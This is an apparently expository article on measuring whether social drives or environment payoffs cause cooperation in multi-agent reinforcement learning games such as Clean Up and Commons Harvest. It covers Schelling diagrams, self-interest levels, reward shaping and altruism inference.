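Before adding a social drive, an experimenter can measure how much the environment already rewards cooperation by training agents only on their own reward and comparing what they earn by cooperating and by defecting. This is useful even in a world without shared rewards, reputations or useful partners, because something else in it may still reward helping. If the experimenter has kept some of those payoffs, the comparison shows how large they are. Much of the published work uses two games, Clean Up and Commons Harvest.

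### Two standard test worlds

In both games, agents walk around a grid, see only part of it and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning works only at short range, so an agent has to leave the orchard to do it. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used the game to study inequity aversion, a drive against unequal rewards. In that version, new waste appears with probability one half at every step, and apples stop growing once waste covers 40% of the river. Each episode starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so no agent can eat until one of them cleans. After that, any agent can eat the new apples, including those that never left the orchard.

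Commons Harvest requires restraint instead of work. The chance that an eaten apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) sets this chance at 2.5% per step with three or more apples nearby, 0.5% with two, 0.1% with one and zero with none. If the number of nearby apples doesn't change, the average wait is 40, 200 or 1,000 steps, and an empty patch never recovers. An agent alone has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but an agent with others around does, because one of them may eat it first.

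### Schelling diagrams

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, uses two lines to show what an agent earns by cooperating, C(x), and by defecting, D(x), when x of the other agents cooperate. At any value of x, the higher line shows which choice earns the agent more.

*Melting Pot 2.0* includes a rowing game in which paddling moves the boat well only if both rowers do it, while flailing moves it slowly whatever the partner does. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) diagrams the payoffs in a six-player game of this kind. An agent that joins three paddlers and two flailers earns about 800 by paddling and about 490 by flailing, so a selfish agent would paddle.

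In the food-sharing example, C(x) − D(x) is p − c added up over an episode, where p is the return from the environment and c is what the agent loses by helping. When C(x) is higher than D(x), the environment already rewards cooperation. The diagram therefore measures the payoff for cooperation even when the experimenter doesn't know where it comes from.

Hughes and colleagues call the incentive to defect fear when few others cooperate, and greed when many do. The prisoner's dilemma has both. A stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch large prey only together, has only fear. Chicken has only greed, because an agent facing a defector does better to give way. An experimenter can use this distinction to choose the agent's partners. In a game with only greed, an agent that cooperates with defectors may be acting in its own interest, so its partners should be cooperators. In a game with only fear,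 cooperating with cooperators may also be self-interested, so its partners should be defectors.

Cooperation in a gridworld can involve thousands of moves, so researchers usually train policies to act as cooperators and defectors. Hughes and colleagues made agents cooperate in their harvest game by preventing them from picking apples in sparse areas, and made agents free-ride in Clean Up by removing their ability to clean. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) took cooperators from groups trained on a common reward and defectors from groups trained on individual rewards.

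The diagram for Clean Up shows greed. Apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough others are cleaning, a defector earns more than a cleaner. The diagram for the open-field version of Commons Harvest shows fear, because an agent earns more by defecting if some of the others defect, but more by holding back if all the others hold back. If someone tested for a restraint drive there by placing one agent among restrained partners, even a selfish agent would show restraint.

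People can misread the diagram by comparing payoffs at different values of x. According to *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even exploited cooperators in both games earn more than agents do when everybody defects. But this doesn't give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate, because it can't make the others cooperate by cooperating itself.

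With the same number x of other cooperators, an exploited agent sometimes scores higher by cooperating than it would by defecting. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew diagrams for versions of the two games with hidden rules, using five copies of the language model GPT-6-Luna. The prompt told cooperators to care about the whole group and defectors to care only about their own score. In the harvest game, defectors scored higher however many others cooperated. In the cleaning game, a lone cleaner among four defectors scored higher than a defector did when nobody cleaned.

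This affects how to interpret another of their experiments, in which five different language models played together. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and it earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. Claude may still have earned more by cleaning than it would have by letting the river fill with waste, so its cleaning was not necessarily self-sacrifice. In the harvest game, where the diagram shows no reward for restraint, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow. A selfish agent might have behaved the same way in both games. To test whether cleaning was a sacrifice, an experimenter would have to make Claude stop cleaning while playing with the same models and see whether its score rose.

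### The self-interest level

A Schelling diagram shows whether cooperation pays a selfish agent. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, offer a way to measure how much concern for others would close the gap when it doesn't. They imagine that the agents agree to a reward exchange. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent i ends up with

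s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

At s = 1 the agents are selfish, and at s = 1/n everyone receives the group's average reward. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share they can keep while each still prefers to cooperate whatever the others do. (At exactly s* an agent may be indifferent, so strictly speaking it has to keep slightly less.)

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent whose partner cooperates gets 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.6. If the partner defects, the agent gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating, all of it from its share of the partner's payoff, and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.8. The agent has to prefer cooperation in both cases, so s* is the lower of the two thresholds, 0.6.

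In the donation game, where the helper loses 1 and the partner gains 3, helping changes the helper's reward by −s + 3(1 − s), or 3 − 4s. This is positive when s is below 0.75, whatever the partner does, so s* = 0.75. In general, if the helper loses c and the partner gains b, s* = b/(b + c).

Reward exchange is closely related to the simple sympathy drive. With two agents, A receives s·e_A + (1 − s)·e_B. Dividing all of A's rewards by s > 0 gives e_A + w·e_B, with w = (1 − s)/s, and doesn't change which actions are best. The self-interest level therefore gives the weakest sympathy drive that makes cooperation worthwhile.

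| Game | Partner defects: cooperate / defect | Partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | s* | Weight w needed on the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | 0 / 1 | 3 / 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Donation game (benefit 3, cost 1) | −1 / 0 | 2 / 3 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Stag hunt | 0 / 1 | 4 / 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Chicken | 1 / 0 | 3 / 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

In the donation game, the threshold weight is c/b, as in the food-sharing example. If helping also brings the helper a return p from the environment, the threshold falls to (c − p)/b and s* rises to b/(b + c − p). A return of 0.5 raises s* from 0.75 to about 0.86. Once p reaches 1, s* is 1 and selfish agents help.

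Tests of a drive can mislead when s* is close to 1, because even a weak drive or a small payoff that the experimenter has overlooked will produce cooperation. When s* is low, agents have strong reasons to defect, so a minor oversight is less likely to make selfish agents cooperate, but a weak drive will also fail to produce cooperation. The best test uses an environment where s* is well below 1 and a drive well above the matching weight.

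Comparing s* between groups of different sizes can mislead, because s* tends to fall as groups grow. In Willis and colleagues' three-player version of the donation game, each cooperator gives up 1 and provides 1.5 to each of the other two players. The cost and total benefit are the same as with two players, but s* falls from 0.75 to 0.6. With seven players it would be 1/3. The weight a player must put on each partner's reward relative to its own, (1 − s*)/((n − 1)s*), is 1/3 in all three cases, so it is the better number to compare.

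The structure of the environment also matters. In another three-player version, each agent can help only one particular neighbour. If the agents share their rewards equally with everyone, s* is again 0.6. If each agent shares only with the one that can help it, it can keep 0.75 of its reward.

The definition of s* also sets a stricter standard than selfish agents need to cooperate, because it requires cooperation to be the best choice whatever the others do. A single round of the donation game has s* = 0.75, yet selfish agents can still sustain cooperation when the game is repeated. A value below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that selfish agents will defect, and the experimenter still has to train some to find out whether they do.

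### Estimating the level by training agents

A four-number payoff table is not enough to calculate s* for a gridworld. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated it by training agents at different levels of sharing. They used seven agents each in Commons Harvest and Clean Up, and five in a third game. Each agent had its own neural network and learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that changes the policy in small steps. Each training stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, and they repeated the whole procedure from five random starting points.

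The researchers first trained selfish agents, starting with one alone and adding others one at a time until the world was full. This let agents learn how apples grow before they had to deal with many others. In Clean Up, pollution normally builds up faster than one agent can remove it, so the researchers scaled the growth of apples and pollution to the number of players. They also started from an agent that had practised in an easier river, where any cleaning made some apples grow.

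In Commons Harvest, groups of two, three and four selfish agents kept the apples growing in all five runs. Groups of five, six and seven quickly ate all the apples, and none grew back. An agent that eats an apple gets the full reward, but the loss from slower regrowth falls on everyone. As the group grows, each agent bears a smaller share of the loss it causes. A test of a restraint drive in this world would therefore need at least five agents.

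Rough arithmetic shows why the change can be so abrupt. Suppose eating an apple too early costs the group L future apples, divided equally among n agents. A selfish agent leaves the apple if L/n is more than 1, so a change between four and five agents would fit an L between 4 and 5. With that L, agents in a group of seven should leave the apple again if they give each other agent's apples a weight of about 0.1. The agents in the experiment needed at least three times that weight. One likely reason is that the calculation assumes an apple left on the tree stays there, whereas in a group that has already collapsed, another agent will eat it.

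Next, the researchers introduced reward exchange. They kept training the same selfish agents while gradually lowering s, so that the weight on each of the others rose in nine steps from 0.05 to 1. They deliberately started from selfish habits because if even these agents came to cooperate, agents would probably learn to cooperate from any starting point.

Finally, they compared the group's total reward at each level with the best total, using Dunnett's test, which compares several sets of results with one reference set. They took s* to be the largest share whose total was not significantly worse than the best, with a threshold of p = 0.1.

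| Share kept, s | Weight on each of the others | Commons Harvest: total reward (p-value) | Clean Up: total reward (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 (0.01) | 3,646 (about 0) |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 (best) | 4,173 (0.06) |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 (0.17) | 4,613 (best) |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 (0.27) | 4,289 (0.20) |

The estimate is therefore at least 0.29 but below 0.33 for Commons Harvest, and at least 0.25 but below 0.29 for Clean Up. The Commons Harvest result is fairly clear, because the total nearly doubles between neighbouring levels. The Clean Up result depends on the statistical threshold, because at the more usual p = 0.05 the total at s = 0.29 would not count as significantly worse, and the estimate would be the same as for Commons Harvest. Willis and colleagues note that more runs or longer training might shift the figures slightly.

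An experimenter can learn more from the whole curve than from s* alone. In Clean Up, agents with a weight of 0.33 already earned 79% of the best total, so they cooperated a great deal before the group reached the threshold for full cooperation. Agents cooperated to some extent even without reward exchange. In a recording of the selfish agents, three cleaned the river at the start, left when apples appeared, and returned when pollution had stopped the growth. After reward exchange, one of the three had become a full-time cleaner that ate no apples and received a share of the reward from the others' apples. Counting cleaned tiles would have shown prosocial behaviour in both groups, so the full-time cleaner is better evidence of what sharing changed.

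The agents' earlier training also affected the result. In a separate check, the researchers put agents that had only trained alone straight into full groups. These agents learned to cooperate at s* and, more slowly, at a slightly larger share, but not without reward exchange. The threshold from the main experiment is therefore conservative, and agents that train with a drive from the start may cooperate at a lower weight than it implies.

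Different versions of the same game can also give different results. In Clean Up, the agents in *SocialJax* needed a weight of 0.5 to come within 5% of the best result, the same weight as in the experiment by Willis and colleagues. But in open-field Commons Harvest they needed a weight of 1, compared with 0.4 in that experiment. The Schelling diagrams for Commons Harvest also differ, as Willis and colleagues found that agents did better by defecting however many others held back. The layouts, training methods and criteria all differed, so an experimenter has to measure s* in the version and with the learning method that the test will use, rather than look it up by the game's name.

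### Building a trustworthy selfish baseline

Selfish agents may fail to cooperate because cooperation doesn't increase their reward, or because they never discovered that it does. Discovery is especially hard in Clean Up, because an agent acting at random has to reach the river, remove enough waste and return to the orchard before it earns anything, and several agents may have to clean together. In *SocialJax*, selfish agents trained with PPO earned an average of 0 in Clean Up. Willis and colleagues also trained selfish agents with PPO, but those agents learned to clean before they faced any competition, and they both cleaned the river and ate apples. An experimenter who used the *SocialJax* agents as a baseline could attribute every apple that Willis and colleagues' agents ate to a social drive, even though those agents were selfish too.

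The same danger explains an odd result from the third game, Externality Mushrooms. Unless they had first trained in smaller groups, selfish agents missed a cooperative strategy that would have benefited them.

One check is to train the same agents on a team reward by setting s to 1/n. If they fail too, the task is probably too hard for them, and the selfish agents' failure isn't evidence about incentives. Agapiou and colleagues trained agents with three learning methods for a billion steps each. In Clean Up, only the versions with shared rewards did significantly better than random when they met unfamiliar partners. The learning methods could therefore produce cooperation, but this doesn't prove that a selfish agent would have gained nothing by cooperating, since a shared reward also makes the benefits of cleaning easier to notice.

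Training agents on a team reward doesn't always show how well a group could do. Each agent is rewarded for everyone's work, so it can't easily tell which of its own actions helped, and it may learn to do nothing while others work. In *SocialJax*, the average return in Clean Up was 970 with a common reward, compared with 1,780 when agents gave each other's rewards half the weight of their own. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues found that seven agents on a team reward collected less in total than one agent alone. The best result from any level of reward sharing, or from a single agent where the game allows it, is therefore a better estimate of the most a group can collect.

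Policies trained on collective reward can work poorly as partners in a later test. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, found that they often coped less well with new social situations than policies trained on individual reward.

Trying several learning methods guards against the weaknesses of any one of them, as long as each agent still learns only from its own reward. Value decomposition networks, which *SocialJax* includes, can't serve as a selfish baseline because they train agents to maximise the team's combined value. Using several methods also doesn't help if they all explore badly in the same way, as the selfish versions of all three methods may have done in Clean Up.

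Agapiou and colleagues offer a more direct check, although they use it to estimate the highest possible scores. They fix the behaviour of some agents and train selfish newcomers to do well among them. An experimenter could use such newcomers to find out whether cooperation is rewarded among the same agents that an agent with the social drive will meet. But this check can fail too, as in one version of Clean Up with three scripted free-riders, where the newcomers did no better than random even though they could have fed themselves by cleaning together.

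Longer training also helps, since selfish agents may discover cooperation late. The selfish baseline should train for at least as long as the agents with the drive, and until its score stops changing. But more steps can't make up for a bad starting point. In the experiments by Agapiou and colleagues, selfish agents didn't learn to clean in a billion steps, while the gradual approach of Willis and colleagues used 18 million steps at each group size.

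The most informative check is to train a group with reward exchange until it cooperates well, then set s to 1 and continue training. These agents have already learned to clean or hold back, so if they stop cooperating, lack of skill can't be the reason. If they continue, selfish agents may be able to sustain cooperation in that environment, and the ordinary baseline may have missed it.

| Team reward | Selfish, from scratch | Selfish, from a cooperative start | Likely explanation |
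|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Not available | The agents can't learn the task |
| Cooperates | Fails | Stops cooperating | Cooperation doesn't pay selfish agents |
| Cooperates | Fails | Keeps cooperating | Cooperation may pay, but the baseline missed it |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Keeps cooperating | The world may already reward cooperation |

The selfish stage of the Commons Harvest experiment comes close to this check. Agents that had learned restraint in groups of four abandoned it when the group grew to five, and eating more raised an agent's rewards until the others also ate more. Inexperience is therefore a poor explanation for the collapse.

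If agents keep cooperating, the experimenter also has to rule out habit, since agents that rarely explore can keep cooperating even when defecting would bring them more reward. Forcing one agent to defect for a while and comparing its reward before and during that period shows whether the others could also have gained by defecting.

Language models need a different baseline. A model trained on human writing may already tend to share or take turns, so leaving out the experimental drive doesn't make it selfish. The defector prompt in *OpenSocialJax* explicitly tells the agent to be selfish but lets it clean if it expects to gain by cleaning. If the prompt forbade cleaning, the experimenter couldn't measure how much a selfish agent would cooperate because of the environment's payoffs.

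## When a social drive only speeds up learning what already pays

A social drive can help an agent discover that cooperating earns more reward from the environment. A selfish baseline may never discover this, so it doesn't cooperate even though it would earn more too. In other environments, an agent without the drive earns more by defecting, and adding the drive makes cooperation its best choice. The difference matters if the environment stops rewarding cooperation, because an agent that cooperated for that reward then has no reason to continue.

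Suppose agent A stands in an orchard beside one ripe apple. Eating it gives A a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A can instead walk to a dirty river, clean it so that new apples grow, and walk back. Agent B is waiting in the orchard and eats three of the new apples as soon as the river is clean. A eats m apples when it returns on the third step. With γ = 0.9, those apples are worth 0.81m to A at the start. A sympathy drive with weight w = 1/3 adds 1 to A's reward when B eats, which is worth 0.9 at the start.

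| A's reward | Eat the apple now | Clean, if m = 4 | Clean, if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own apples only | 1 | 3.24 | 0.81 |
| Own apples plus sympathy | 1 | 4.14 | 1.71 |

If m = 4, cleaning is best with or without the drive. The drive can still help an agent that is still learning, because its reward comes at the moment of cleaning, one step before A gets its own apples. If m = 1, a selfish agent should eat the apple at once, and the drive reverses that choice. In both cases, an experimenter who compared sympathetic agents with poorly trained selfish ones would see the sympathetic agents clean and the selfish ones stay in the orchard.

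### Extra rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Programmers often add rewards to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. The added rewards can teach an agent to do the wrong thing. In a well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned extra reward for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop to collect that reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that can't cause this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

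F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and gives it back by moving down again. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel in the sum. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. All policies start from the same state, so this term changes their returns by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

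In the orchard, let Φ be 0 at the start, 1 at the river, 2 after cleaning and 0 at the end. Walking to the river then gives A an extra 0.9, cleaning adds 0.8, and finishing subtracts 2. Discounted to the start, these add up to 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0, so cleaning is still worth 3.24 if m = 4 and 0.81 if m = 1. A gets early encouragement to clean in both worlds, but if m = 1 it should eventually learn to eat the apple instead.

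Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, can make a worse policy look best in some world. The sympathy drive in the example is such a change, and it reverses A's choice if m = 1 but not if m = 4.

A designer can accidentally write a reward that is close to potential-based. Suppose a drive rewards A for every rise in B's food level and penalises A equally for every fall. If A raises the level by 1 and it drops back ten steps later, A gets 1 now and loses 1 later, so the help is worth 1 − γ¹⁰ in total. That is 0.65 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.10 at γ = 0.99. The drive rewards A as soon as it helps, but gives a patient agent almost no lasting reason to help. A drive that rewards A for B's food level at every step doesn't have this problem.

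### What carries over to several agents

With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive it. Once the other agents' policies are held fixed, the argument is the same as for one agent. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also proved the converse, that any other added reward can change the equilibria of some game.

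Such a reward can still leave a game's equilibria unchanged. *ARMS* (2026) shows that this happens in games without chance events if, with the others' policies fixed, the old and new rewards rank every possible course of events in the same order for each agent. In the orchard, the sympathy drive keeps the order if m = 4 and reverses it if m = 1.

But a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a game where the first agent chooses between a safe payoff of 9 and a gamble. If it gambles, both agents get 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, Q-learners ended up matching 72% of the time. A potential that encouraged matching raised this to 100%, and one that encouraged mismatching lowered it to 0%. The agents encouraged to mismatch took the safe option rather than settling on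 mismatching, which isn't an equilibrium. They did learn to mismatch when they received a bonus of 30 for it that wasn't potential-based.

The same paper proves that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose value estimates start higher by Φ(s). In the proof by Bertrand and colleagues described earlier, optimistic initial estimates led selfish agents to cooperate. A drive could produce the same result by making cooperation look promising early on.

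Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, came close to testing this. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with γ = 0.9, so selfish agents could already sustain cooperation through win-stay, lose-shift. They shaped one Q-learner's rewards, using the values of that strategy as potentials, and paired it with an ordinary Q-learner. At the 25th percentile of runs, the shaped learner averaged 2.25 per round, compared with 1.51 for an unshaped learner. The medians were almost identical, at about 2.78, so shaping mainly prevented failures.

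When its partner always cooperated, the shaped learner learned to exploit it almost every round. It averaged 3.965 out of a possible 4, the same as the unshaped learner, so the shaping had not made it any kinder. A partner that never retaliates is therefore a useful check on any drive that seems to produce cooperation.

### Inequity aversion as an early signal

It is harder to tell what a drive did in a gridworld. Hughes and colleagues adapted their inequity-averse drive from an economic model of human behaviour. Agent i in a group of N receives

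uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its own reward and the sums run over the other agents. The α term penalises the agent for having less than others, and the β term penalises it for having more. The researchers compare these terms to envy and guilt. Since agents rarely eat at the same moment, the formula compares running totals of recent reward, eᵢ(t) = γλ·eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t), in which λ controls how fast old rewards fade.

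The best settings were α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one of five agents has a running total of 6 and the others have 2, guilt subtracts 0.2 from the richest agent's reward at that step, while envy subtracts 5 from the reward of each of the others.

Selfish agents failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either Clean Up or the researchers' version of Commons Harvest. In Clean Up, groups of five agents with a guilt drive earned much more, with two of them regularly cleaning the river. Most of the group needed the drive, because agents without it exploited those with it. Envy didn't help in Clean Up. In the harvest game, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples. It fined agents that ate too many, giving up 1 unit of reward to take 50 from its target. The group lost a great deal of reward to these fines.

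The other four agents in that group had no social drive. They held back because overeating led to fines, which for them were an environment payoff. Someone who measured only the group's restraint could easily credit it to a social drive that four of the five agents lacked.

Hughes and colleagues give two explanations for why inequity aversion helps. One is that it changes the payoffs, since guilt makes defecting less rewarding and envy motivates agents to punish defectors. The other is that it acts as an "early warning system". In Clean Up, the harm from a neglected river appears long after an agent chooses to stay in the orchard, and reinforcement learners find it hard to connect the two. Guilt penalises an agent as soon as it earns more than the others. Cleaning is the quickest way to reduce the penalty, because it produces apples for the others.

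To test the second explanation, the researchers delayed the drive's signal. The benefit of guilt in Clean Up disappeared, and envy in the harvest game worked only when its signal coincided with overeating. These results show that timing matters, but not that the drive left the best behaviour unchanged. A late penalty is hard to learn from, whether it only signals a cost the agent would bear anyway or adds a new one.

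Guilt could also have changed the incentives. Although β is only 0.05, each apple stays in the running total and lowers the agent's reward again at every later step. For an agent that remains ahead of everyone else, the discounted penalties for one apple add up to β/(1 − γ²λ). With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.97, for example, this is about 1.0, as much as the reward for the apple itself.

A simpler experiment by the same researchers gives direct evidence that the drive can change what is best for an agent. They put two agents in separate rooms, only one of which had apples. The agent with the apples could press a button that sent its uneaten apples to the other room. Pressing it could only reduce that agent's own reward, with nothing to gain later. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish agents, which didn't press it.

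In Clean Up, the drive may have both helped agents discover cleaning and kept them doing it. Willis and colleagues' selfish agents learned to clean after starting in an easier river, which suggests that part of the problem for the selfish agents here was also discovering that cleaning pays. But the two games differed in some details, and only further training without the drive could show whether the guilty agents had come to depend on it.

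### Altruism combined with fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents with a drive that combines concern for the other's reward with a preference for equality. If both returns are positive, agent A maximises

u = [αR_A^ρ + (1 − α)R_B^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where R_A and R_B are the two agents' discounted future rewards. The number α is the weight on A's own return. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted average, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality. After a preliminary search, the researchers chose α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 for Clean Up. Two apples each are then worth 2 to A. Giving all four to B would be worth 2.8 at ρ = 1, but is worth only 0.67 at ρ = 0.2.

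In the harder version of Clean Up, the cleaning beam failed half the time. Ten pairs of agents trained for 50,000 episodes under each method, and an agent counted as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode.

| Training | Pairs in which both agents cleaned | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Average reward of the pair | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
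| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |

The agents rewarded for the pair's average are the most informative comparison. They too would have received more reward if both agents in a pair had cleaned, but all ten pairs settled on one cleaner and one free-rider. At least part of the new drive's advantage over them therefore came from how well the agents learned.

Judging by the equality scores, the poorer agent in a pair with the drive earned roughly 0.12 per step, slightly more than the 0.10 earned by the free-rider in a selfish pair. Both selfish agents would therefore have gained if they had switched together to the behaviour of the pairs with the drive. But we can't infer from this whether a selfish agent would clean beside a partner that was already cleaning, or free-ride.

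Varying the settings one at a time helped separate the effects of altruism from those of fairness. Agents cleaned more as the weight on the other's return rose, although rewards became very unequal at the most selfless settings. A stronger preference for equality made the agents divide the cleaning more evenly but had no significant effect on how much they cleaned in total.

In the harvest game, the pair with the drive earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish agents, 0.58 for agents trained on the average reward and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. This comparison used a single random seed. The other pairs improved quickly and then got worse, while the pair with the drive learned slowly and ended close to their earlier peak. Selfish incentives can't fully explain the decline, because the agents trained on the average reward also got worse, even though this lowered their own reward.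 Such incentives would explain why the selfish agents abandoned the productive way of harvesting they had found, if overeating benefited each of them.

In both games, agents with the drive improved slowly and were still improving when training ended, so the drive didn't speed up learning in the ordinary sense. A drive can help agents find a better outcome even if they take longer to reach it.

### Why behaviour in one world fits many rewards

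A selfish agent and one whose social drive is potential-based shaping have the same best policies, so even perfect observation of their final behaviour can't tell them apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that leave various kinds of behaviour unchanged. It treats this ambiguity as more or less serious depending on what the reward will be used for. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour in the orchard at m = 4 are interchangeable for predicting behaviour there, but can lead to opposite predictions at m = 1.

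Observing behaviour in several tasks reduces the ambiguity. In the food-sharing example, helping reduces A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 3. A helps when p + 3w > 1, where p is the reward the environment returns to A for helping and w is the weight A gives to B's benefit. If A helps at p = 2, w must be above −1/3, so A could still be selfish or even mildly spiteful. If A also helps at p = 0, w must be above 1/3. If A then refuses at p = −0.5, w can be at most 1/2. The last two tests therefore place w between 1/3 and 1/2, whereas more tests with generous rewards would have added almost nothing.

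Comparing worlds that differ only in p may not show which drive an agent has. Instead of sympathy, A might have a fixed bonus for giving, regardless of how much B benefits. An agent with a bonus of 1.2 and a sympathetic agent with w = 0.4 behave identically at every value of p as long as b = 3. If the experimenter lowers the benefit to b = 1 and sets p to 0, the sympathetic agent gets only 0.4 from helping and stops, while the agent with the fixed bonus continues.

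### Inferring how altruistic an agent is

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this idea into a method for estimating altruism from recorded behaviour. They assume that each agent i in a group of n maximises

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' own rewards),

where rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself. Here λᵢ is its altruism level, which is zero for a selfish agent and negative for a spiteful one. The method has to estimate both parts from behaviour alone.

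Records from a single group aren't enough to identify the agents' rewards, because rewards that differ by potential-based shaping fit the records equally well, even if the experimenter knows every altruism level. The researchers solve this by watching the same agents with different partners. Changing partners changes the consequences of an agent's actions, so a reward that explains its behaviour in one group may not explain it in another. They proved that two groups per agent can be enough to identify every altruism level exactly, and each agent's own rewards up to a constant, provided the groups create sufficiently different conditions. With one more agent than a group needs, three groups can cover everyone in the best case.

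The practical version first estimates the agents' policies from the records, then looks for rewards and altruism levels that would make those policies close to best responses to one another. In random three-player games with 512 states, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024, on a scale where 1 is the expected error of random guessing. With the same number of records from a single group, the error was 0.352.

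A second test used a small kitchen in which two of three chefs worked each shift. All the chefs were selfish or slightly spiteful, and the method estimated their altruism with an error of 0.008, compared with 0.076 from one pair alone. Partners built from the inferred rewards, with chosen levels of altruism, helped the chefs almost as well as partners built from the true rewards. When the partners were built from the rewards of a rival method that hadn't separated the two parts properly, raising their altruism didn't help the chefs and sometimes made them worse off.

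This is close to what an experimenter needs to separate a drive from a payoff, because a bonus for handing over food would count towards rᵢ and concern for the recipient towards λᵢ. But the method assumes that agents know what the others want, are equally altruistic towards everyone, and behave nearly optimally. It also assumes that each agent's own reward depends only on the state and its own actions. An agent that still shares out of habit would look more altruistic than it is, and so might one that shares to protect its reputation, if the recorded state leaves reputation out. The demonstrations also came from simulated agents that fitted the model, in worlds of at most 3,420 states, and the method could use the rules of those worlds.

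### Tests that separate the two roles

In a simulation, the simplest direct test is to set the drive's weight to zero once the agents cooperate and let them keep learning, as in the earlier check with reward exchange. If m = 4 in the orchard, A should keep cleaning, because cleaning brings it more reward than eating the apple even without the drive. If m = 1, A should return to eating the apple once it has tried that often enough to learn that it brings more reward.

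If cooperation stops after the drive is removed, the drive was probably supplying the incentive. But a sudden change in reward also makes the agent's value estimates wrong, which could by itself disrupt cooperation for a while. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a method that gradually reduces an added reward to zero during training. Fading out a social drive this way gives the estimates time to adjust. Removing the drive from one agent at a time also helps, because if all the agents lose it at once, one agent's early mistake can set off retaliation by the rest.

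If cooperation continues and isn't just habit, selfish agents can probably sustain it, but the drive may still have been essential for reaching it. As in the matching game, the drive may have led the agents to one equilibrium when selfish learners would usually have reached another.

Another test is to train the selfish baseline for far longer. If it catches up, the drive only sped up learning. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because a learner can get stuck permanently. In the matching game, shaped and unshaped agents had exactly the same equilibria, yet the gap between 100% and 72% remained after 100,000 episodes. The agents with the drive should also get the extra training, in case their cooperation is temporary.

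The third test changes the payoff while holding the drive fixed, which can show how much incentive the drive adds. In the orchard, a selfish agent that has learned the world well cleans if 0.81m > 1, that is, if it expects more than about 1.23 apples for itself. Potential-based shaping does not change this threshold. With the sympathy drive, A cleans if 0.81m + 0.9 > 1, so about 0.12 apples are enough. The experimenter can vary m from episode to episode, use the average as A's payoff, and lower that average until each kind of agent stops cleaning. If both stop at about the same point, the drive was only helping agents learn. If the agents with the drive keep cleaning well below the selfish threshold, the drive itself adds an incentive to clean.

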